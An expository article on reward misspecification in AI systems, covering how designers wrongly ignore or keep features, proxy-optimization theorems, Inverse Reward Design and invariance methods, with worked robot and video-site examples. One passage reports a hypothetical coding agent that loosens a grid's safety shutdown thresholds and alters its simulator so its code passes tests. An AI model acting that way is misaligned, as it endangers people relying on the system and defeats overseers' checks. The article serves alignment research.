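# Errors in deciding which features an AI specification should ignore

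## What it means for a specification to ignore a feature

A specification defines what counts as good behavior for an AI system. It can be a mathematical formula, a scoring model trained on people's judgements, a set of target answers, or a rule in plain English. Every specification responds to some features of a situation and ignores the rest. A feature is any describable property, such as the number of words in an answer, the opinion a user has voiced, or the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop. Designers often decide in advance which features a specification should ignore. They can make the mistake of ignoring a feature that matters to the people the system serves, or of letting one that doesn't matter affect the score.

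### The coffee robot

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table where a laptop stands open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulate this task with four features: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Three features are enough here. Let u be the uprightness of the cup, from 0 to 1, t the duration of the trip in seconds, and d the distance in metres at which the cup passes the laptop. The score is a weighted sum, which is also the form that Merker and colleagues use:

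score = 10u − t + w·d

A formula like this, which assigns a number to what the robot does, is a reward function. The policy is the part of the system that maps situations to actions. Training or planning searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

Suppose the robot has two routes and holds the cup equally steady on both (u = 0.95). The short route takes 6 seconds and passes 5 centimetres from the laptop. The long one takes 8 seconds and stays 40 centimetres away. The designer thinks of the laptop as furniture and sets w to zero. The short route then scores 3.5 and the long one 1.5, so the robot carries a full cup right past the laptop. With w at 10, the short route scores 4.0 and the long one 5.5, so the robot takes the long route. It does so whenever w is above about 5.7.

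For many tasks, nobody can write such a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred output in each pair higher. They then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) notes that each comparison carries at most one bit of information about what the person wants, so the method often needs thousands of them. The reward that the system optimizes, whether written by a person or learned by an algorithm, is called the proxy reward, and the reward that the designers care about is called the true reward.

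### Invariance

A score is invariant to a feature if it is equal for any two situations that differ only in that feature. In symbols, f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ agree on everything else. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write the condition as f(g(x)) = f(x) in *Position*, a paper on consistency in language models. Here g changes the input, for instance by altering only the opinion expressed in a user's message. The coffee score with w = 0 is exactly invariant to laptop distance.

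The words "only in that feature" matter because distance and time change together on this table. Keeping further from the laptop takes more time, so a score that is invariant to distance still falls as distance grows, because t increases. The robot will therefore reliably pass close to the laptop, even though the score has no term for it.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition. The model must make the same prediction for the input as it is and as the whole input would have been had the feature taken another value: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). Suppose a model that predicts how helpful shoppers will find a product review must be invariant to the reviewer's enthusiasm. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, and detail is helpful. The model must disregard that extra detail too, because enthusiasm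 produced it. A designer who says that enthusiasm shouldn't matter may or may not want that.

Neither version settles whether the feature matters to people. Veitch and colleagues' definition constrains the model's prediction, while the intuition behind it concerns the true label. They leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in each problem. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an invariance test as varying "a property that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant", so a model can pass the test even if the analyst's belief is false. Here, "declared invariance" means any invariance that a designer imposes because they believe the feature should be causally irrelevant or have decided that it should not count.

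"Invariance" has another meaning in the reward-learning literature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies changes to the reward function that leave something else the same, such as the data a learner would see or the set of optimal policies. For example, doubling every weight in the coffee score doubles each route's score, so the best route stays best. Another such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Over a whole trip the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. Reward functions related by an invariance in this sense are interchangeable, but each may still depend on every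 feature.

### The two errors

A specification wrongly ignores a feature if changing the feature does not change the score, even though the people the system serves care about it. It wrongly keeps a feature if changing the feature changes the score, even though those people have no reason to care about it.

The first error is setting w to zero while the cup is full. The second is giving weight to a feature that should be ignored. Suppose a person taught the robot by demonstration, with an apple on the table that always happened to be near the laptop. Every route that kept away from the laptop also kept away from the apple, so an algorithm that infers weights from those demonstrations may give weight to distance from the apple. The robot would then take detours to avoid apples. Distance from the apple is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with good routes in the data but does not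 make a route good. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as spurious features in its own simulated coffee task, all with a true weight of zero.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adds that a robot's features can also be at the wrong level of abstraction. For example, a robot that avoids laptops but drips coffee on a phone has a feature that is too narrow. In the terms used here, it wrongly ignores the distance to the phone. In the paper's tests on simple navigation tasks, where the best possible score was 1, a method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the sole fault was a missing feature, 0.95 when it was a leftover irrelevant one, and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. So wrongly keeping a feature may do little harm, presumably because the expert demonstrations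 in those tests let the learner give it a small weight. The apple example shows what can happen when the demonstrations are less helpful.

### Three claims of irrelevance

"The laptop doesn't matter" can mean several things, and designers easily run them together.

Ignoring a feature can mean that the feature never matters, so that no change to it, in any situation, would make the outcome better or worse. The director's name in a film review is such a feature if the task is to tell whether the review is favourable. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, observe that a review calling a Spielberg film brilliant stays favourable if anybody else's name replaces Spielberg's.

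This is a strong claim, and demonstrations alone can't establish it. A person who passes the laptop at varying distances may not care about the distance, or may have been busy keeping the cup level. In the model that Merker and colleagues use, each feature has a true weight and a level of attention, and only their product affects the demonstrations. When attention is zero, every value of the weight fits the demonstrations equally well. To address this, they flag features whose values vary widely between demonstrations and ask the person about them by name. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such a question improved the learned reward a little, by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Demonstrations that people gave without guidance, or after watching the robot's current behaviour, made it slightly worse.

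Even then, the robot does not ask about every feature. A language model first removes those it rates as irrelevant to the task, so it now makes a decision that the designer used to make. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use that rating to pull each feature's weight towards zero, with a stronger pull when the feature is rated more likely to be irrelevant. The robot then shows people pairs of routes and tells them which features to attend to. The calculation assumes that they attend to nothing else, so their answers cannot raise a weight that the language model has wrongly pushed down.

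A weaker claim is that the feature does not matter in this context. Distance from a laptop matters a great deal when the robot's cup is full and much less when it is empty. Distance from a stove is irrelevant while the stove is off. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds this dependence on context into the features, so that when the stove is off, the recalibrated feature takes the same value at every distance, while the person's general preference for safety stays the same. Now suppose that engineers take the sensible precaution of training the coffee robot with empty cups. A laptop weight of zero is then right for every trip in the training data, and every test on those trips will confirm it, but it will be wrong as soon as the robot carries a full cup.

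Negation words correlate with contradiction in datasets where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, so researchers have often listed them as spurious features. Joshi and colleagues separate two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature changes the right label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. "Not" is often high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model needs it but should never rely on it alone. When they removed such necessary features from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly.

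Finally, a designer may mean only that, in the data at hand, the feature adds nothing once the others are known. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) show in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* that such a feature may still be needed. In a simplified form of their example, a label is true when exactly one of A and B is true, and a third feature, C, is always the opposite of B. B and C are each redundant given the other, but removing both makes the label unpredictable. John and colleagues call B and C weakly relevant, and reserve "irrelevant" for features that never help, whichever others are known.

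In the coffee case, suppose that the laptop always stood beside the short route during training, and that each extra second a route took meant another 17.5 centimetres of distance from the laptop. The distance can then be calculated from the time. If the designer drops the laptop feature and lets an algorithm refit the remaining weights to people's ratings, the algorithm can find a score that agrees with the full one on every training route: 10u + 0.75t − 10. This score rewards slowness because slower routes were farther from the laptop in training. If somebody then moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the score still rewards slowness, even though slower routes may no longer be farther from the laptop.

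| Laptop | Route | Seconds | Clearance (m) | Full score (w = 10) | Refitted score, no laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place | Short | 6 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Old place | Long | 8 | 0.40 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| New place | Short | 6 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| New place | Long | 8 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Under the refitted score, the robot still takes the long way round, which now passes 5 centimetres from the keyboard. (Under the designer's original score, with w = 0 and a penalty on time, the robot takes the better route after the move, but only by luck.) The reward itself is wrong here, unlike in goal misgeneralization, where a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues some other goal in new conditions.

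*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to argue that correlations alone cannot show a designer whether changing a feature would change the verdict. If people who review pizza happen to be pleased and people who review sushi do not, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although swapping the dish would not change the verdict. If instead favourable sentences are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and unfavourable ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the verdict by itself, yet changing either one flips it. Eisenstein concludes that telling these cases apart requires domain knowledge.

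### Why designers do it, and where

Designers have decent reasons to take the risk. One is that ignoring irrelevant features can reduce the data a system needs. Hwang and colleagues simulate people for whom each of five features may attract, repel or be irrelevant, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five. Their method uses a language model to mark the irrelevant parts of the robot's surroundings. It beat earlier methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Designers may also want to prevent shortcuts, such as padding an answer or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Pres and colleagues treat the second, sycophancy, as a failure of invariance, but concede that requiring invariance may make a model harmfully rigid where sensitivity to context helps.

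Fairness is a different motive for ignoring a feature. When the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the condition that Veitch and colleagues define coincides with an established criterion, counterfactual fairness. But a designer may know that an attribute predicts the outcome and still decide on moral grounds that it must not count, even if none of the three claims of irrelevance is true.

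The decision can enter a system at several points:

- The designer can omit the feature from the objective, as with w = 0.
- A mask can blank out the feature in the input, so that the model never receives it.
- A penalty during training can lower the model's marks whenever its output changes along with the feature.
- Developers can add paired or altered training examples that differ in the feature and carry the same label.
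- A symmetric architecture gives the same output when the feature changes, whatever values training assigns to its parameters.
- A written rule can instruct a language model, or the people who rate its answers, to disregard the feature.

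## Leaving a feature out of the objective

The simplest way to make a specification ignore a feature is to leave the feature out. The rest of the objective can still affect that feature. With w at zero, the coffee robot reliably passes close to the laptop to save time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

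### When omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which this must happen. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists a number for each attribute. The person's true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the limited shared resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

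The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and that increases with each of those J. The robot then moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy reaches its upper limit or keeps approaching it. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

The first theorem is that if the state settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and raise the proxy, so the state would not yet be the best one for the proxy.

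In the smallest case, a video site divides 10 units of effort between advertising revenue, a, and its users' well-being, b, so that a + b = 10. True utility is ln a + ln b, the proxy is ln a, and the site starts at a = 2, b = 8.

| a | b | Proxy, ln a | True utility, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

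The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises until the split is even, returns to its starting value at (8, 2), and then falls without limit as b approaches zero.

A finite floor may make the omission harmless. If a regulation kept b at 3 or above, the site would end at (7, 3) with a true utility of 3.04, better than where it started. The second theorem therefore requires the floor of an unmentioned attribute to be low enough. It also requires that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Under both conditions, optimizing any proxy of this kind eventually lowers true utility to u or below, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

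Replacing the logarithms with a plain sum shows why compactness matters. If true utility is a + b and b can go negative, like a debt, the robot can move units from b to a forever while the total stays at 10. The states worth 10 then form a line that never ends. With logarithms, each further unit added to a raises true utility by less and each further unit taken from b lowers it by more, so the exchange must eventually reduce true utility.

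The result also depends on the shared allowance, because the robot would gain nothing by cutting b if a and b had separate allowances. Designers can easily miss this, since attributes that seem unrelated may still compete for time, space, money or attention. For example, laptop clearance and trip duration compete when a robot has to cross that particular table, though they otherwise have little to do with each other.

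Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes it, true utility rises, levels off and then drops. In this example, the same eventual loss occurs whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

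### Why early improvement proves little

A designer who watched the video site from a = 2 to a = 5 would see both the proxy and true utility go up. This increase reflects the starting point, where revenue was scarce and well-being plentiful, and is almost no evidence about whether leaving out well-being is safe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses: (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, which start at 0.5 and 0.125, so moving effort to revenue raises utility. They are equal at (5, 5), and moving more effort to revenue beyond that point lowers utility. If the site had started at (8, 2), optimizing the same proxy would have done harm from the first step. Designers probably tend to specify whatever seems to be lacking at the time, so an incomplete objective is likely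 to look good early on.

A proxy that mentions every attribute can still lead to bad outcomes. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticises the model for considering only proxies that drop attributes, when a proxy might instead mention them all in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. If the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can drive true utility down to a given level if and only if some state at that level or below is undominated, meaning that no attribute can be raised without lowering another. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet some proxies that rise with both are highest where satisfaction is completely sacrificed.

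On the video site, a proxy can include well-being and still do badly if its weights are far enough off. With 99 ln a + ln b, the site ends at (9.9, 0.1). With weights of 2 to 1, however, it ends at about (6.7, 3.3), with a true utility of 3.10, close to the best possible. Any ratio below 4 to 1 leaves the site better off than at the start, so in this example even a rough weight on well-being is much better than none. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist but don't address how likely training is to produce one.

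### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot's instructions refer to the full state, at least by keeping every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The proxy is then true utility with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

This requires the robot to recognise and protect a set of attributes that may be large and unknown, which is much of what the designer failed to do. It can also rule out useful work. With well-being fixed at 8 and no spare effort, the video site cannot raise revenue, so it never reaches the better split at (5, 5).

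The second remedy is for the person to inspect the state at regular intervals and either send the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a before the first inspection. In the worst case, the best policy is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. Under this assumption, if the person always puts the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the proxy, true utility rises with the proxy near the current state. On the video site, the person would make revenue the proxy at (2, 8) and stop at (5, 5), or switch the proxy to well-being if the site had gone past that point.

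The robot must also move slowly enough for the person to react and not interfere with the updates. Above all, the person has to know which attributes matter most at the moment. A designer who has wrongly declared an attribute irrelevant will leave it out of every new proxy.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result but requires the assumptions of both. If the robot holds all other attributes fixed while the person repeatedly names the most and least sensitive ones, the process converges on the best feasible state.

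### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, disputes Russell's remark on the ground that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. This is partly right, because if unhappy users might leave and reduce advertising revenue, a system unsure about the effect has reason to leave well-being alone. But this protects well-being only as a means to revenue. If b has no effect on a, uncertainty about the environment doesn't change which state gives the highest ln a, though uncertainty about the objective would help.

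*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes only that this reward leads to good behavior in the environments where the designer developed it. In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. The designer never thought about lava, so the stated reward gives it a weight of zero, which taken literally means that lava is harmless. Under the paper's approach, the robot remains uncertain about whether lava is harmful, because the designer developed the reward in environments without lava.

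Let w̃ be the stated weights, w* the true weights and M the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, that the robot collects when it follows w̃ in M. The probability of a set of true weights is then

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior probability of w*, before the designer states a reward. The number β sets how much to trust the designer's skill. The exponential term is larger for true weights under which the behavior produced by the stated reward would have been good. Z(w*) sums the same term over all the other rewards the designer could have stated, so weights don't become more probable just by making every behavior look good.

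Training contains no lava, so the lava total is zero for the stated reward and for every alternative. The true weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the probability distribution over that weight stays as it was before training. The robot learns nothing about lava from the stated weight of zero, but it does learn from the stated weight on grass, which it could cross in training.

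A robot with this uncertainty may still drive into the lava if it maximises its average score. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and crossing one square of it saves time worth 2 points. Crossing then gains 2 points on average, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use risk-averse planning, which samples possible weights and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. Crossing now scores −8, so the robot goes round.

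"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper measures the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava and did substantially better than planning with the stated reward as written.

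In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The stated reward relied on one of them, although training gave no reason to prefer it. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

In a harder test, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50-dimensional readings instead. The designer fitted a linear reward to readings from dirt, grass and the target. The results were much the same as in the simple case, but every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort the readings into those three types. Planning with the stated reward did worse because the classifier could label a lava square as the target. Inverse Reward Design did worse because it had to infer the weights, and how uncertain they were, from behavior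 planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. A pot of gold that never appeared in training has the same uncertain weight as lava, so the robot avoids both. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Their version handles only linear rewards and has to solve a planning problem explicitly. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by letting a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating each one as evidence about the true reward. This made the designer's work easier and improved performance.

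Inverse Reward Design helps most with features that the designer never had reason to consider, and less with features that the designer saw and dismissed. Suppose the laptop was on the coffee robot's training table and the designer still set w to zero. The robot then passed 5 centimetres from the laptop in training, which is poor behavior if the true w is above 5.7. Because the method assumes that the stated reward worked well in training, it would lower the probability of weights above 5.7 and make the designer's mistake look better supported.

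### The comparison with contracts

Economists have long studied the same difficulty between people as the principal-agent problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but people can rarely write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

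Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each in reward design, where designers overlook side effects, save on engineering, and cannot yet build some of the rewards they would like. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Parties may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, much like the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

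Contracts are always incomplete, but they often work, largely because law and custom supply the missing terms. A buyer of peas doesn't have to write that the peas must be edible. The robot in the theorem has nothing comparable and will sacrifice anything the proxy omits. Inverse Reward Design supplies one implied term, roughly "be careful with anything that was absent when I wrote this". *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes drawing on law, including broad standards such as fiduciary duty, which people can apply to situations that existing rules don't cover. A language model that judges which features matter to a robot's task, as in the work of Merker and colleagues, also fills gaps with common knowledge, though it may fill them wrongly.

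The analogy is imperfect because a human agent has their own interests and needs a contract that gives them a reason to serve the principal, while an AI system has, in principle, only the goal that its designer sets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict still arises once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the same economic framework to ask for whom a system is aligned, and what is given up to align it. A model with only one person leaves that question out. On the video site, the principal might be the advertisers, who could write down everything they care about and still leave out what matters to users.

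### Does weaker optimization avoid the problem?

The theorem concerns a robot that pushes its proxy to the limit, and real systems usually stop well short of that. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's remark is likely to hold when maximising some variables takes them to unusual values, but says it might not hold when they need only reach plausible ones. A video site that aims for revenue of 5 and stops there could finish at the best split, but it could equally finish at a = 5 and b = 0.1, because the target doesn't constrain b. The outcome depends on how the system chooses among the states that meet the target.

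A quantilizer limits optimization more systematically by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of the available options. Cross and colleagues suggest such designs as a way forward. Suppose the video site can choose any split of 10 units, with each split equally likely to begin with, and scores the splits by ln a. Choosing at random from all the splits gives an average true utility of 2.61. Choosing from the top three quarters raises the average to 2.78, but it falls back to 2.61 for the top half, to 1.25 for the top tenth, and to about −1 for the top hundredth.

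In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is a proxy carrying that much information which, when optimized to some limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. Developers already commonly limit optimization by penalising a language model for moving far from its pretrained version or by stopping training early.

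Optimizing a proxy less strongly can avoid harm, and even a poor proxy can be useful. For a very capable agent that pursues a fixed, outcome-based proxy, Marklund and colleagues derive the minimum information the proxy must carry for the agent to avoid catastrophe. They argue that this amount is prohibitively large in complex environments. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Their main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so it may overstate the requirement for reward models that generalize. An extension allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but the requirement can remain very large.

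The limit is hard to choose in practice. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a good amount of optimization exists, but not how to find it, and the proxy's value doesn't show when that amount has been exceeded. On the video site, ln a rises smoothly through both the best split at a = 5 and the break-even point at a = 8. Only somebody who tracks users' well-being would notice either point, and a designer who has decided that well-being is irrelevant has no reason to measure it.

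## Building irrelevance into a model: masks, symmetric architectures and altered training data

When a designer writes an objective by hand, ignoring a feature takes no effort, because its weight w stays at zero. But a learned reward model or classifier takes in a description of the whole situation, and training may give weight to any part of it, so a designer who wants the model to ignore something has to intervene in the learning.

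Designers can use a hard or a soft constraint to keep a model from relying on a feature. A hard constraint makes it impossible for the output to depend on the feature, either by deleting the feature from the input or by building a network whose structure cancels it out. A soft constraint leaves the feature in the input and discourages the model from using it. If the designer is wrong and the feature matters, a model with a hard constraint can't learn to use it.

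### Masking the input

Masked IRL, a robot-learning method from Hwang and colleagues, comes in both versions. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. A robot arm delivers a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state at each moment: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Someone demonstrates a route and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model, GPT-4o, then marks each number with a 1 if it matters for that instruction and a 0 if it does not. For this instruction, a correct mask keeps six numbers, the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

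The hard version multiplies the state by the mask, so that a zero replaces every number marked irrelevant. The soft version leaves the state alone and adds a penalty to the training objective:

L_mask = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

In this formula, s is a state along the demonstrated route, ℓ is the instruction, r is the learned reward, and m_j is the mask's entry for number j. The state s^(j) is a copy of s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j alone. E is an average over demonstrations. If number j is marked relevant, 1 − m_j = 0 and it adds no penalty. Training minimises L_IRL + λ·L_mask, where L_IRL is low when the reward makes the demonstrated routes probable, and λ is the weight of the invariance penalty.

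The effect is easiest to see if the reward is a plain weighted sum. When number j has weight w, adding a random amount between 0 and 1 changes the reward by |w|/2 on average, so the penalty comes to λ|w|/2 for every state. The learner sets w to zero unless doing so would cost more in fit to the demonstrations than it saves in penalty. The soft mask is therefore a presumption, and strong enough evidence can overturn it. Under the hard mask no amount of evidence can, because the number is zero in every demonstration. (Hwang and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, so this arithmetic is only a guide to their case.)

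They compared the two versions on simulated people, measuring how often the learned reward scored the better of two unseen routes higher. The baseline was a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. With perfect masks, taken from each simulated person's true preferences, both versions beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, the soft version still beat the baseline, but the hard version did poorly. Its disadvantage was greatest with many demonstrations, which fits the idea that extra data cannot restore a deleted input.

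Hwang and colleagues also measured regret on a real robot arm, meaning the true reward lost by choosing the route that the learned reward rates highest. With the soft version, regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's under perfect masks and 44.8% lower under GPT-4o's, so most of the benefit remained despite the errors in GPT-4o's masks.

### Which way the masks err

Precision and recall measure the mask's two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the numbers the mask keeps that are relevant, so low precision means it keeps numbers it should ignore. Recall is the share of all relevant numbers that the mask keeps, so low recall means it ignores numbers it should keep.

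| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o's masks never discarded a number that mattered, though about a fifth of the numbers they kept were unnecessary. The ambiguous instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). With these, the masks discarded 9% of the numbers that mattered, and nearly half of the numbers they kept were unnecessary.

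A second language model, GPT-5, clarifies ambiguous instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and guessing what the person meant. This restored much of the lost precision, but recall fell slightly further. Hwang and colleagues describe the clarified instructions as better on all metrics, which is true of precision and the combined F1 score but not of recall. The drop in recall is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, wrong guesses may explain it. The clarified commands included the intended one only 76.4% of the time, and a definite but wrong command, such as "Stay away from the table", can cause the mask to remove the laptop altogether.

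A combined score like F1 gives equal weight to omitting a number the robot needs and including one it doesn't, although the omission usually does more harm.

### The price of a false symmetry

A symmetric architecture is a hard method that deletes no part of the input. The designer ties the network's parameters together so that it must give the same output for an input and every transformed version of it, such as an image and its rotations. Equivariance is a more general form in which the output must change to match the transformation. If the scene flips left to right, for example, so does the robot's action. The network therefore does not have to learn the symmetry from examples. Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues report in *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2026) that exploiting symmetry can dramatically improve generalization and reduce the data a model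 needs. Their guarantees assume that the symmetry is known and true.

If the symmetry is false, simple counting gives the least damage it can do. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, consider the set of all inputs that the declared symmetry can turn into one another. The network must give the whole set a single answer. If the correct labels within the set differ, the best available answer is the most common label, and the network gets the rest wrong. Let p be the share of a set that carries its most common label, and let c_p be the share of all inputs that lie in sets with that value of p. Then

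accuracy ≤ Σ_p c_p · p

Suppose that ten printed digits are equally common and a designer requires a model to give an image the same label when it is turned by 180 degrees. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the model can label at most half of the 6s and 9s combined correctly. If no other digits collide, it can still label the other eight correctly every time. Its accuracy is therefore at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of training data.

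This version of the bound assumes that a transformed input is as common as the original. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) remove that assumption in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. The minimum error is then the probability of every label except the most probable one in each set, added up over all the sets. If 6s made up 15% of the digits and 9s 5%, a symmetric network would do best by calling them all 6. Its maximum accuracy would rise to 95%, but it would misread every 9. Average accuracy can therefore look better when the people or objects that the false symmetry harms are rare.

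Wang and colleagues tested the prediction with a network that is invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. On printed digits it scored 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary network. Almost all of the loss came from 6s, where accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%, and 9s, where it dropped from 96.1% to 76.2%. The symmetric network did slightly better than the 90% ceiling, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6.

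A designer who had thought only of 6 and 9 would have underestimated how much accuracy the symmetric network lost on handwritten digits. It was less accurate on 2s (91.8% against 98.6%) and on 5s (95.0% against 98.5%), because a handwritten 2 flipped vertically can pass for a 5. It also lost accuracy on 4s and 7s, which can resemble each other after a quarter turn and a flip.

When the output is a number and not a label, the best single answer for a set is the mean of the correct values, and the squared error that remains is their variance. So

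error ≥ Σ P(set) · Var(set)

with an integral in place of the sum when there are infinitely many sets. Take the coffee robot with w = 10, and suppose that a reward model must score each route the same wherever the laptop stands. The short route is worth 4.0 with the laptop in its old place and 7.5 with it in the new one. If the two places are equally common, the best single prediction is 5.75, with an average squared error of 1.75², or about 3.06. The long route is worth 5.5 or 2.0, so the best prediction is 3.75, with the same error. The robot now takes the short route every time. This is right when the laptop is in the new place and loses 1.5 points when it is in the old one.

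The main drawback of these bounds, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that using them requires knowing how common each input is and, in practice, which inputs have different correct answers. Designers can partly compensate by using statistical tests to check a symmetry against data before building it in.

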